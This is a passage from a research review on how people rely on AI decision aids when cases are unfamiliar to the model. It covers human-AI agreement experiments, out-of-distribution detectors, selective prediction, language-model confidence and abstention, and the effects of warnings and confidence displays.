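Lower agreement with the AI is also easy to misread as healthy suspicion. In the pretrial and reoffending tasks, people's answers matched the AI's roughly ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar defendants. But matches also became rarer among people who never saw the AI's predictions and so could not have been reacting to them. In the reoffending task, the drop was statistically significant in all three groups that didn't see the predictions and in only one of the three that did. People and the model apparently judged young defendants differently, whether or not anyone doubted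 the model.

In the pretrial task, people who saw the predictions rejected more of the wrong ones when the defendant was unfamiliar, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Liu and colleagues then checked whether people agreed with right predictions more often than with wrong ones. Among those who saw the predictions for unfamiliar defendants, only one group clearly did, both in this task and in the reoffending task. That group had tried interactive explanations beforehand and then worked with fixed ones. With so many groups and comparisons, it would be risky to conclude that this combination works.

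In the biography task, agreement was instead slightly higher on the short, unfamiliar biographies, although the difference was under four points and significant in only one group. People accepted more of the AI's right answers on these biographies without generally accepting more of its wrong ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer texts make people more confident, so they overrule the AI more often when it is right. But the short biographies may simply have been easier for people, since those without help were also more accurate on them and matched the AI's right answers more often.

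On unfamiliar cases in the pretrial and biography tasks, people who saw the AI's wrong predictions gave the same wrong answers more often than people who judged the same kind of case without seeing the predictions. Interactive explanations did not reduce this overreliance, though participants in the pretrial and reoffending tasks found the aid more useful when it included these explanations.

A 22-year-old defendant would have looked ordinary to the participants, who saw seven facts such as age, prior arrests and type of offense. To recognize the case as unfamiliar to the model, they would have had to know that the model had learned only from older people. The experiments measured how people used the AI on such cases, but not whether they could recognize them. Judges might have done better than the participants, who were recruited online and had no experience predicting what defendants would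 do.

### Relying more on an aid that has become worse

In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift, a change in the inputs the model receives. They found that people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call this result surprising in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*.

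This is less surprising if people rely more on an aid when they are less sure of their own answer. In Liu and colleagues' pilot study, participants felt more confident about biographies than about defendants because a biography seemed to contain enough information for a decision. An unusual case can also make a person unsure. If the case is unusual for the model too, the person may turn to the model just when its advice is worst.

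The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In Liu and colleagues' tasks, agreement on young defendants fell partly because people and the model reached different conclusions on their own. People can give an aid's advice more weight than before and still agree with it less often, if their own first answers differ from it more often. To separate agreement from the weight people give the advice, researchers have to record people's answers before showing them the advice.

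### Deciding in advance where to trust a model

Lai and colleagues had 240 people recruited online decide in advance which kinds of online comment a model could be trusted to check for abuse, rather than judge comments one at a time. A participant could search for comments containing a particular word, see which ones the model labeled toxic, and decide whether to trust the model on comments with that word. The resulting system reported a comment only if it contained a chosen word and the model labeled it toxic.

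The researchers compared this with the model alone and with reporting every comment that contains a chosen word, a method many moderators already use. They mainly measured precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic. One model was trained on comments from the same community, and the other on different data.

With the model trained on the community's own comments, people's rules and the model together did better than either alone, a result called complementary performance. With the other model, adding the rules still improved on the model alone. But the combination did no better than reporting every comment that contained a chosen word, so moderators would have gained nothing by adding the model on unfamiliar comments.

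The improvement over the model alone doesn't prove that people had learned where the model was reliable. Comments that contain an insult are more likely to be toxic, so restricting the model to them can raise its precision even if the person has learned nothing about the model. Lai and colleagues had expected people to find it harder to tell where the unfamiliar model could be trusted, because its behavior is likely to follow patterns that make less sense.

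Moderators did notice a model's failure when they had to deal with the results. Lai and colleagues let a version of their model report comments in a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because it raised so many false alarms. Like the nurses with the sepsis alerts, the moderators could judge the model by many alarms rather than by one case.

### When people and models make the same mistakes

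A person can correct an aid only on cases where the person is right and the aid is wrong. Such cases seem to have been rare among the familiar defendants in Liu and colleagues' pretrial task, where people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions about as often as with its right ones. If the same was true of people who worked without help, the accuracies in the table imply that they were also wrong on about 80% of the cases the AI got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, the figure would have been 39%.

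Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out what such shared mistakes imply for a user who doesn't know how accurate a model is. Suppose someone makes a numerical forecast *u*, a model makes a forecast *m*, and the outcome turns out to be *y*, all measured as differences from their averages. The person has already made the best use of their own information and now considers adding a small fraction *b* of the model's forecast to their own. Their expected squared error changes by

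b² × Var(m) − 2b × [Cov(m, y) − Cov(m, u)]

Var(m) measures how much the model's forecasts vary, and the covariance, Cov, measures how closely two quantities move together. A small positive *b* reduces the error only if the model's forecasts covary more with the outcome than with the person's forecasts. A model that mostly repeats what the person thinks can fail this test even if its forecasts are fairly accurate.

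For example, let Var(m) be 1, Cov(m, u) be 0.3 and *b* be 0.2. On familiar cases, where Cov(m, y) is 0.5, using the model lowers the person's expected squared error by 0.04. If Cov(m, y) drops to 0.2 on unfamiliar cases and the person keeps using the model in the same way, using it raises the expected squared error by 0.08. The model's forecasts are still related to the outcome, but the person now gives them too much weight.

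A person can compare a model's forecasts with their own by asking it many questions, but checking the forecasts against reality requires outcomes, which may be expensive to obtain. A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but would have to run the experiments to check the predictions. Results from earlier experiments may not help the scientist judge the model's predictions about a new kind of experiment.

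Byun and Wilder prove that a user can be sure of some benefit from a model if its forecasts are related to the outcome by at least some known minimum and its errors are not positively correlated with the user's. If the errors are positively correlated, the model must be more accurate, or the user less accurate, to guarantee a benefit. The result applies even to a perfectly rational user, so it doesn't depend on people being too trusting or too suspicious.

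Byun and Wilder contrast their result with 2022 work by Steyvers and other researchers, who combined people's and models' confidence in their answers. That work gives conditions under which a person and a model together do better than several people or several models. Its theoretical analysis assumes that whoever combines the answers knows how good each source is, but after a distribution shift, it is possible that nobody knows this.

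Real forecasts seem to be in the difficult range. Byun and Wilder compared people's and language models' predictions on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling a model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

### Language models on the questions they are least sure of

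Outsiders can't easily tell which questions are unfamiliar to a language model, because they don't know what it was trained on. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked instead at questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Low confidence doesn't always mean that a question is unfamiliar, since a familiar question can be ambiguous, but it does identify questions on which the model needs help.

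The researchers collected 1,886 questions that tested specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and detecting deception. More than 420 people answered them without help, several per question. On the test questions used for comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Using people's answers on exactly those questions, and the model's on the rest, would have given an accuracy of 77.8%. Choosing between the two answers by stated confidence gave 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the model alone. The model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to which questions people should take over.

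These figures also suggest that many of the same questions were hard for both people and the model. The majority of people were right on about 60% of the questions the model got right, but on about 29% of those it got wrong. If a system passed people exactly the questions the model got wrong, they would therefore correct fewer than a third of them.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident in each subject. Even on these, people alone did worse than the model, getting 28.4% right compared with its 37.7%. Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before they answered. They got 38.3% right, which is ahead of the model by less than one question out of the 122 tested.

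Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong. Seeing a second option therefore did not clearly help people reject a wrong answer, even on questions the researchers selected because the model was unsure.

In another version, the model broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to people. This improved people's accuracy by 10 points on one set of fact-finding questions and by 25 points on questions about long texts, but didn't improve their accuracy at detecting deception. The researchers think the smaller questions dealt with what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. People who answer only the parts left to them can't correct a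 mistake in how the model divided up the problem.

People did better in a legal task described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where they checked whether default judgments met a series of requirements. Courts can give these judgments when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers who used an AI assistant generally did better than both the assistant alone and reviewers without it. They caught most but not all of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice.

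The results show that a person can correct an aid without being more accurate than it is. Reviewers working alone were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement, but reviewers with its help were more accurate than the assistant on most of them. This may be because checking a recommendation about a specific requirement against the documents is easier than finding the answer without knowing where to look. The results compare one requirement with another, so they don't show whether reviewers would catch as many mistakes on unusual filings.

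## How software detects unfamiliar inputs

Users may not have to recognize unfamiliar cases if software can do it for them. A detector scores each input and flags those that seem unlike the training data. The aid can then show a warning with its advice, or abstain, meaning it withholds the advice. How well either option works depends on how often the detector is right.

### Scores from the model's output

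The simplest score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Hendrycks and Gimpel found it useful for ranking inputs even though the number itself is misleading. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average score of 91%, but most real digits scored even higher, so the score still separated digits from noise with an AUC of 0.90.

The highest probability ignores the overall size of the class scores, which is why it was 88% for both the cat photo (scores of 8 and 6) and the airplane (−5 and −7) in the earlier example. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the size of the scores instead:

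E(x) = −T × ln[exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the class scores, and T is a constant, usually 1. High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The cat's energy is −8.1 and the airplane's is 4.9, so the detector can tell them apart. In a real example from the paper, a familiar photo had a top probability of 1.00 and an energy of −11.19, while an unfamiliar one had a top probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

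On a classifier of small photographs, the energy score caught an average of 67% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 49% for the highest probability. But the average AUC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUC fell on two of the six sets of unfamiliar images.

### Distance from the training examples

Before a neural network computes class scores, it turns the input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. A detector can measure how far this representation is from those of the training examples. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud with center μ_c, and all the clouds as having the same shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ. The distance of a representation r from the closest cloud, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is (in squared form)

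M(x) = minimum over classes c of (r − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in features that vary little within a class. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A two-unit difference from the center adds (2/2)² = 1 to the squared distance for the first feature but (2/0.5)² = 16 for the second.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the assumption about the clouds' shape. Its method scales every representation to length 1 and judges how unfamiliar an input is by its distance to the k-th closest training example.

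Neither method can detect a difference that the representation leaves out. If a program for adult X-rays represents an infant's thymus the same way as an adult's diseased lung, the distance will be small and the detector will not flag the image.

### When unfamiliar images seem more typical than familiar ones

A more direct approach is to train a second model to estimate each input's likelihood p(x) under the training distribution, and to flag inputs with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely. It failed when they trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and tested it on photographs of house numbers.

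Likelihoods are given in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, and the model typically gave house numbers a density about 2^3,300 times higher. A detector based on this score would have flagged the CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers. Averaging five separately trained models did not help, and images of a single uniform color got the highest likelihood of all.

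The explanation of Nalisnick and colleagues is that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. A simple model shows why this matters. If a model treats each pixel value as normally distributed with variance σ², then images with the same mean and a variance of s² have an expected log density per value of

−½ ln(2πσ²) − s²/(2σ²)

The model assigns higher density to images with lower variance, even if it has described its own training images perfectly. The variance of the house numbers was 11–21% lower than that of the CIFAR-10 photographs in each color channel. Making images grayer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

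*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can assign such high likelihoods to images of house numbers yet never generate one. The probability of generating an image from a region is the region's density multiplied by its volume. If a region holds a thousandth of the probability in a ten-thousandth of the volume, its density is ten times the average, but the model will generate an image from it only once in a thousand tries. Simple images can occupy very thin regions of this kind. The paper's detector therefore accepts an image as familiar only if its likelihood is high and the region around it is not too thin. This method matched or beat other detectors built on the same models.

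*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes another repair, which tests whether the likelihood of a set of images is close to what is normal for the training data. An unusually high likelihood can therefore mark the images as unfamiliar. But when a model trained on celebrity faces was tested on CIFAR-10, the likelihoods overlapped so much that the test could not reliably reject the unfamiliar images. *Resultant* (2024) still described the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved.

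### Setting the threshold

If a high score S(x) means that an input x is familiar, the detector flags x whenever S(x) is below a threshold λ. Developers usually choose λ so that 95% of familiar test cases pass, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5% as long as the familiar cases stay the same. They can't set the hit rate, the share of unfamiliar cases the detector catches, in the same way, because it depends on which unfamiliar cases arrive.

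Researchers often report "FPR95", the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. The hit rate is 100% minus FPR95. They also report the AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a detector with a high AUC can still have a modest hit rate.

### Why the closest cases are the hardest

Many researchers use the same collection of tests, *OpenOOD v1.5*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues. It separates "near" images, which resemble the training classes, from "far" ones, which have little in common with them. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a recent detector built on a model that links images with text:

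| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUC | Hit rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | Near: objects from other categories (NINCO) | 0.842 | 39% |
| ImageNet | Far: surface textures | 0.967 | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | Near: CIFAR-10 | 0.842 | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far: handwritten digits | 0.9997 | 99.99% |

Near images are hard to detect because they share the features the model has learned to look for. If the cat-and-dog classifier gives a fox a score of 7 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", the fox's energy is about −7.05, close to the cat's −8.1, and some real dogs will have higher energy than the fox. The same happens with text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper articles. The model's highest probability separated newspaper articles from tweets with an AUC of 0.80, but the AUC was only 0.61 for blog posts,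 which are closer in style to newspapers.

Detectors therefore tend to work best on the inputs that people least need help spotting. Anyone who knows the 100 categories can see that a handwritten digit is not in any of them, but an object that resembles one of the categories is easier to mistake for a member of it.

Gains on far images can also hide losses on near ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested an alternative to the highest probability on ImageNet. It did much better on far images, especially textures, but consistently worse on one of the near sets. Near images are also not always harder to detect than far ones. In *AOE* (2026), using the highest probability with a model trained on CIFAR-100 detected 45% of near images and 41% of far ones.

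No detector works best for every classifier and every set of unfamiliar images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that had the same architecture but different training. The best detector depended on the training. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, then got slightly worse as accuracy rose further. An update that improves an aid's advice can therefore make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the ranking of detectors also changes with how unfamiliar the images are, which a developer can't know in advance. They propose choosing detectors by measuring the geometry of a model's internal representation,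 which requires no unfamiliar images.

These tests mostly use objects from new categories, whereas an aid may be given X-rays from a new hospital that show familiar diseases. Detectors that use only the input can't detect pure concept shift, such as a change in which disease a fever indicates.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases or detecting errors

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well detectors separate familiar images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the AUC for three of the detectors. GRAM uses statistics from many layers of the network.

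| Score | Unfamiliar images against correctly classified familiar ones | Unfamiliar images against misclassified familiar ones | Correct against misclassified familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM is good at recognizing unfamiliar images but no better than guessing at finding errors on familiar ones. A warning based on it would not alert a doctor to an ambiguous image from a typical patient. The highest probability that a classifier assigns to any label often cannot be used to tell misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but this may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether to believe the answer.

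### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a very good detector will be wrong about most of the cases it flags if unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose that 2% of cases are unfamiliar and that a detector catches 95% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 cases:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

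Only 190 of the 680 flagged cases, or 28%, are unfamiliar. In general, if p is the share of unfamiliar cases, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

With a hit rate of 39%, as on the near ImageNet images, the share of flags that are correct drops to 14%. If 20% of cases were unfamiliar, about 83% of the original detector's flags would be correct. The AUC doesn't show what share of flags would be correct, because it stays the same however rare unfamiliar cases are.

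The aid can also be right about an input that was correctly flagged as unfamiliar. If the aid is right on 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and the flags are otherwise unrelated to its errors, about 100 of the 680 flagged answers will be wrong. Flagged advice is 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as advice in general, but it is still right 85% of the time. A user who is right 80% of the time without the aid would lose accuracy by overriding every flagged answer. Flags can still help users decide which answers to check, although most checks will find nothing wrong.

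### Answering only some of the cases

An aid that withholds answers it is likely to get wrong performs selective prediction. It combines a model f, which produces answers, with a rule g, which decides when to give them:

g(x) = 1 (answer) if S(x) ≥ λ, and 0 (abstain) otherwise

Coverage is the share of cases the aid answers, P(g(x) = 1). Selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong, P(f(x) ≠ y | g(x) = 1). Raising λ lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective error if the score tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

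For example, suppose an aid's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If it answers only when its confidence is at least t, its coverage is 2(1 − t) and its error rate on the cases it answers is (1 − t)/2, a quarter of the coverage. At a threshold of 90%, it answers 20% of cases and gets 5% of those wrong.

Now suppose a fifth of the cases are unfamiliar. The aid is as confident on these as on the others, but it gets only 60% of the unfamiliar ones right, whatever its confidence. At coverage c, the error rate is 0.8 × c/4 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.2c + 0.08.

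| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Error if all cases are familiar | Error if a fifth are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 25% | 28% |
| 70% | 60% | 15% | 20% |
| 80% | 40% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 5% | 12% |

A developer who chose the 90% threshold to keep errors at 5% would get 12%, and no threshold could bring the error below 8%. Coverage doesn't change in this example, so users would see the aid answer as often as before. If the aid were more confident on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, a stricter threshold could raise the error. If its confidence fell on unfamiliar cases, it would answer fewer of them and the error would stay lower, but users would have to decide more cases without advice.

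### Estimating a language model's confidence

A language model's answers don't come from a fixed list of classes, and one answer can have many wordings. One way to estimate its confidence is to ask the same question several times, group the answers that have the same meaning, and measure how spread out they are. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

If all ten answers agree, the entropy H is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is about 0.33, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday have an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. High entropy can also mean that the question is ambiguous, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer will have low entropy.

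Developers can also train a model to estimate whether its own answers are correct. They grade its answers to questions with known solutions, then train it to predict which answers are right or to respond "I don't know." Some researchers instead train a small classifier to make this prediction from the model's internal state. Either way, the self-assessment is learned from a particular set of questions, so it may fail on unfamiliar ones just as the answers do.

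In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. All of the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

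A second experiment made failure costly. Each model received nine job offers, one after another, and saw the result of each job it accepted. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The model could do half of the jobs, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned about nothing.

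The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer jobs, which is selective prediction at lower coverage, rather than by getting better at telling which ones they could do. A model that accepts 80% of the jobs it can do and 60% of those it can't earns 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.60, or 10 cents per offer. It could earn more by being stricter, even with the same ability to tell them apart. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so their losses came from estimates that were too high.

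In the third experiment, ten models worked through about 500 longer software tasks and updated their estimates after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at predicting success after finishing than after the first step, and models trained to reason did no better than the others. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025 and have since been superseded. All the tasks involved programming. In the first two experiments, Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the tasks before giving their estimates.

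### Tests of whether language models decline to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on questions from 20 datasets. It focused on questions that models should decline to answer, such as those with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in math and science, which such training focuses on. Careful instructions helped, but did not fix the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty.

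*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to state that a problem has no solution. A detector that reads a model's internal state might therefore catch some cases that the model's answer doesn't reveal.

Results also depend on what counts as abstaining. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that can search for information, counts "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a problem with the question. A model can therefore pass by giving an answer with a strong enough caveat, in which case the user is warned but still sees the answer. Many of the questions in such tests have no definite answer for anyone, so a model that handles them well may still answer confidently when a pharmacist asks about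 a well-documented drug interaction that the model never learned.

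## What people do when a warning accompanies the advice

A warning is a notice, shown beside the advice, that the case is unfamiliar to the AI or that its answer is uncertain. Users still see the advice and make the decision, so a warning helps only if they act differently on the flagged cases. In experiments they often do, but most of the warnings tested were more accurate than those from a real detector would be.

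### Correcting every prediction by a similar amount

When the advice is a number, such as a price or a sales forecast, people can adjust it instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) examines how they do this. Ideally, people would adjust the advice more on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. The researchers expected the adjustments to be too similar in size, a habit they call naive adjusting.

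Suppose an aid that predicts delivery times has learned only from trips of up to 10 miles. Its predictions are 2 minutes too low for such trips and 12 minutes too low for longer ones. If half the trips are long, a dispatcher who adds 7 minutes to every prediction is right on average but wrong by 5 minutes on each trip. A dispatcher who distinguishes partly between the two kinds adds

(1 − k) × ideal adjustment for this trip + k × average ideal adjustment

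where k runs from 0, for a full distinction, to 1, for none. The remaining error is k × 5 minutes.

In the first online experiment, people who saw a mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind. People had trouble switching between small corrections and large ones. The need for large corrections can't fully explain the errors, because people who saw only unfamiliar cases came much closer to the best prediction.

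The second experiment added a warning when a case's features were outliers relative to the training data, an "endorsement" when they were not, or both kinds of notice. The last column of the table combines the two experiments, assuming that people who saw no notices did equally badly in each.

| Notice | Reduction in distance from the best prediction | Distance, if people who see only one kind of case score 1 |
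|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4–2.8 |
| Endorsement on familiar cases | 28% | 1.7–2.0 |
| Warning on unfamiliar cases | 35% | 1.6–1.8 |
| Both | 49% | 1.2–1.4 |

If every unfamiliar case carries a warning, people can infer that a case without one is familiar, so an endorsement adds no information. Yet people did best when they received both warnings and endorsements. They may have needed a reminder on each case more than they needed the information.

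The third experiment included cases just outside the training range, such as a 10.5-mile delivery in the example. The aid may predict such a trip almost as well as a familiar one, so a warning could lead people to correct its prediction too much. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that warnings and endorsements remained effective when these borderline cases were included.

The warnings were correct by definition, because the researchers knew which feature values were outliers. A company that keeps its training data in a table can also identify outliers, for instance by checking whether a trip is longer than 10 miles. But an X-ray has no short list of features to check, and outsiders can't see a language model's training data. Checking features one at a time would also miss a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, since each number is ordinary on its own. Even a correct warning doesn't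 show people how to correct the aid's estimate. A dispatcher who doesn't know that the aid underestimates long trips might adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

### Marking doubtful numbers in a search answer

A warning can also point to a particular part of an answer. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some used ordinary web search and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5. In the last comparison, the model tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Of the people with the AI tool, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with ordinary search. The wrong figure was suspiciously small for a large vehicle, but nobody who saw it looked it up again.

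In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool built on GPT-3, which let researchers see the probability of each piece of text. For one group, the tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw green marks on the more probable measurements. On the comparison where the model tended to make mistakes, 26% of people without marks chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colors.

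People improved mainly because they checked. The researchers counted follow-up searches among participants whose first search had asked for the whole comparison:

| | Followed up when the first answer was usually right (second task) | Followed up when it was usually wrong (third task) |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Marks | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

If a follow-up search counts as distrust, the marks produced a hit rate of about 48% and a false-alarm rate of about 21%. That ratio of hits to false alarms would be too low to justify overriding a very accurate aid, but an unnecessary search only takes some time. The marks did not significantly change how reliable people thought the tool was, and about half of those who saw marks in the third task did not follow up.

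Spatharioti and colleagues designed the study so that the red marks would be informative. They secretly gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for every search except the first in the third task. Its errors therefore tended to occur where its confidence was low, and anyone who searched again was likely to get the right figure. The marks would not help if a model were confidently wrong, because no red mark would appear, or if it repeated its error on the second search.

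### Highlights that programmers ignored

Low probability is a much less reliable sign of error in computer code. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short, faulty programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer corrected one program without highlights, one with highlights on the code that Codex had given the lowest probability, and one with highlights on the code that people were most likely to edit. To identify the code people were likely to edit, the researchers had watched other programmers correct the same programs and selected whatever at least four out of six had changed.

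| | No highlights | Least probable code highlighted | Code likely to be edited highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests the program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted code that programmers kept | – | 74% | 35% |
| The same code, kept by programmers who saw no highlights | – | 77% | 54% |

Highlighting the least probable code had almost no effect on what programmers changed. Highlighting the code that others had edited made them more likely to change it, and they finished faster than with the probability highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

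One program was meant to write a number in base 7 but added an extra zero to the end of every result. The probability highlights fell on correct words such as "if" and "return", while the highlights based on editing marked only the zero. A word in a program can have a low probability because many other words would also work. For example, a programmer can give a new variable almost any name, so no single name is very probable. An SUV's cargo space has only one correct value, so a low probability there is more likely to mean that the model lacks the correct figure.

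The more useful highlights relied on other people's corrections to the same code, which no ordinary detector has. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that developers could train a general version on records of how programmers edit AI-written code. Participants gave even the better highlights only a neutral rating for usefulness, partly because the highlights did not show whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

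### General disclaimers and live confidence displays

A disclaimer that an AI can make mistakes appears with every answer, so it can't help people decide which answers to doubt. If it has any effect, it probably makes them warier of every answer, which lowers their accuracy if the aid is generally more accurate than they are.

Information about the current case can be more useful than a general reliability figure. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied pilots who used an aid to deal with ice forming on their aircraft in flight. The researchers suspected that people misjudge when to follow such aids partly because they know only the aid's overall reliability, so they tested a display that continually updated the aid's confidence. Slides from the NDIA, a US defense-industry association, describe the display as showing the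 current confidence and how it had changed over time. According to *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, pilots who saw the updated values made more accurate decisions than pilots who had only an overall reliability figure.

Later results are mixed. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* lists several studies in which reliability displays had positive effects. But another paper is titled *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*. In Rechkemmer and Yin's dating experiment, higher model confidence changed people's beliefs about the model but did not clearly change their answers, which suggests one way a display can fail.

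People can also overlook a display that is plainly relevant. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people look for potholes with a drone that could inspect the road automatically. When the weather turned bad, the image on the screen became hard to see, the sound changed, and an indicator showed a large drop in the drone's reliability. The automatic inspection became less reliable than the participants' own inspection. Yet participants who had only the indicator kept using the automatic inspection about as often as before.

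Other participants received an additional cue when their choices suggested that they trusted the drone too much or too little. In bad weather, all four groups that received cues were better at telling potholes from undamaged road than the group without cues. The difference was statistically significant only for a verbal cue, and differences in overall accuracy were not significant. To give such a cue, the system must detect that it has become less reliable than the person. A drone can estimate this from visibility, but an X-ray program at a new hospital may have no equivalent measurement.

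### Showing more confidence than the aid has

In some experiments, people have benefited from advice shown with exaggerated confidence instead of a warning. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to identify the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, detect sarcasm, or guess whether someone had a high or low income. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then change their response. The "AI" advice was actually the average response of earlier participants, and it was right 78–90% of the time. In earlier rounds, people were right 64–73% of the time before seeing advice, so many would have done better to follow it more often.

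The researchers raised the displayed confidence with a formula. If the advice has confidence p, at least 50%, and A is its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], the scale shows

1 / (1 + exp[−(αA + β)])

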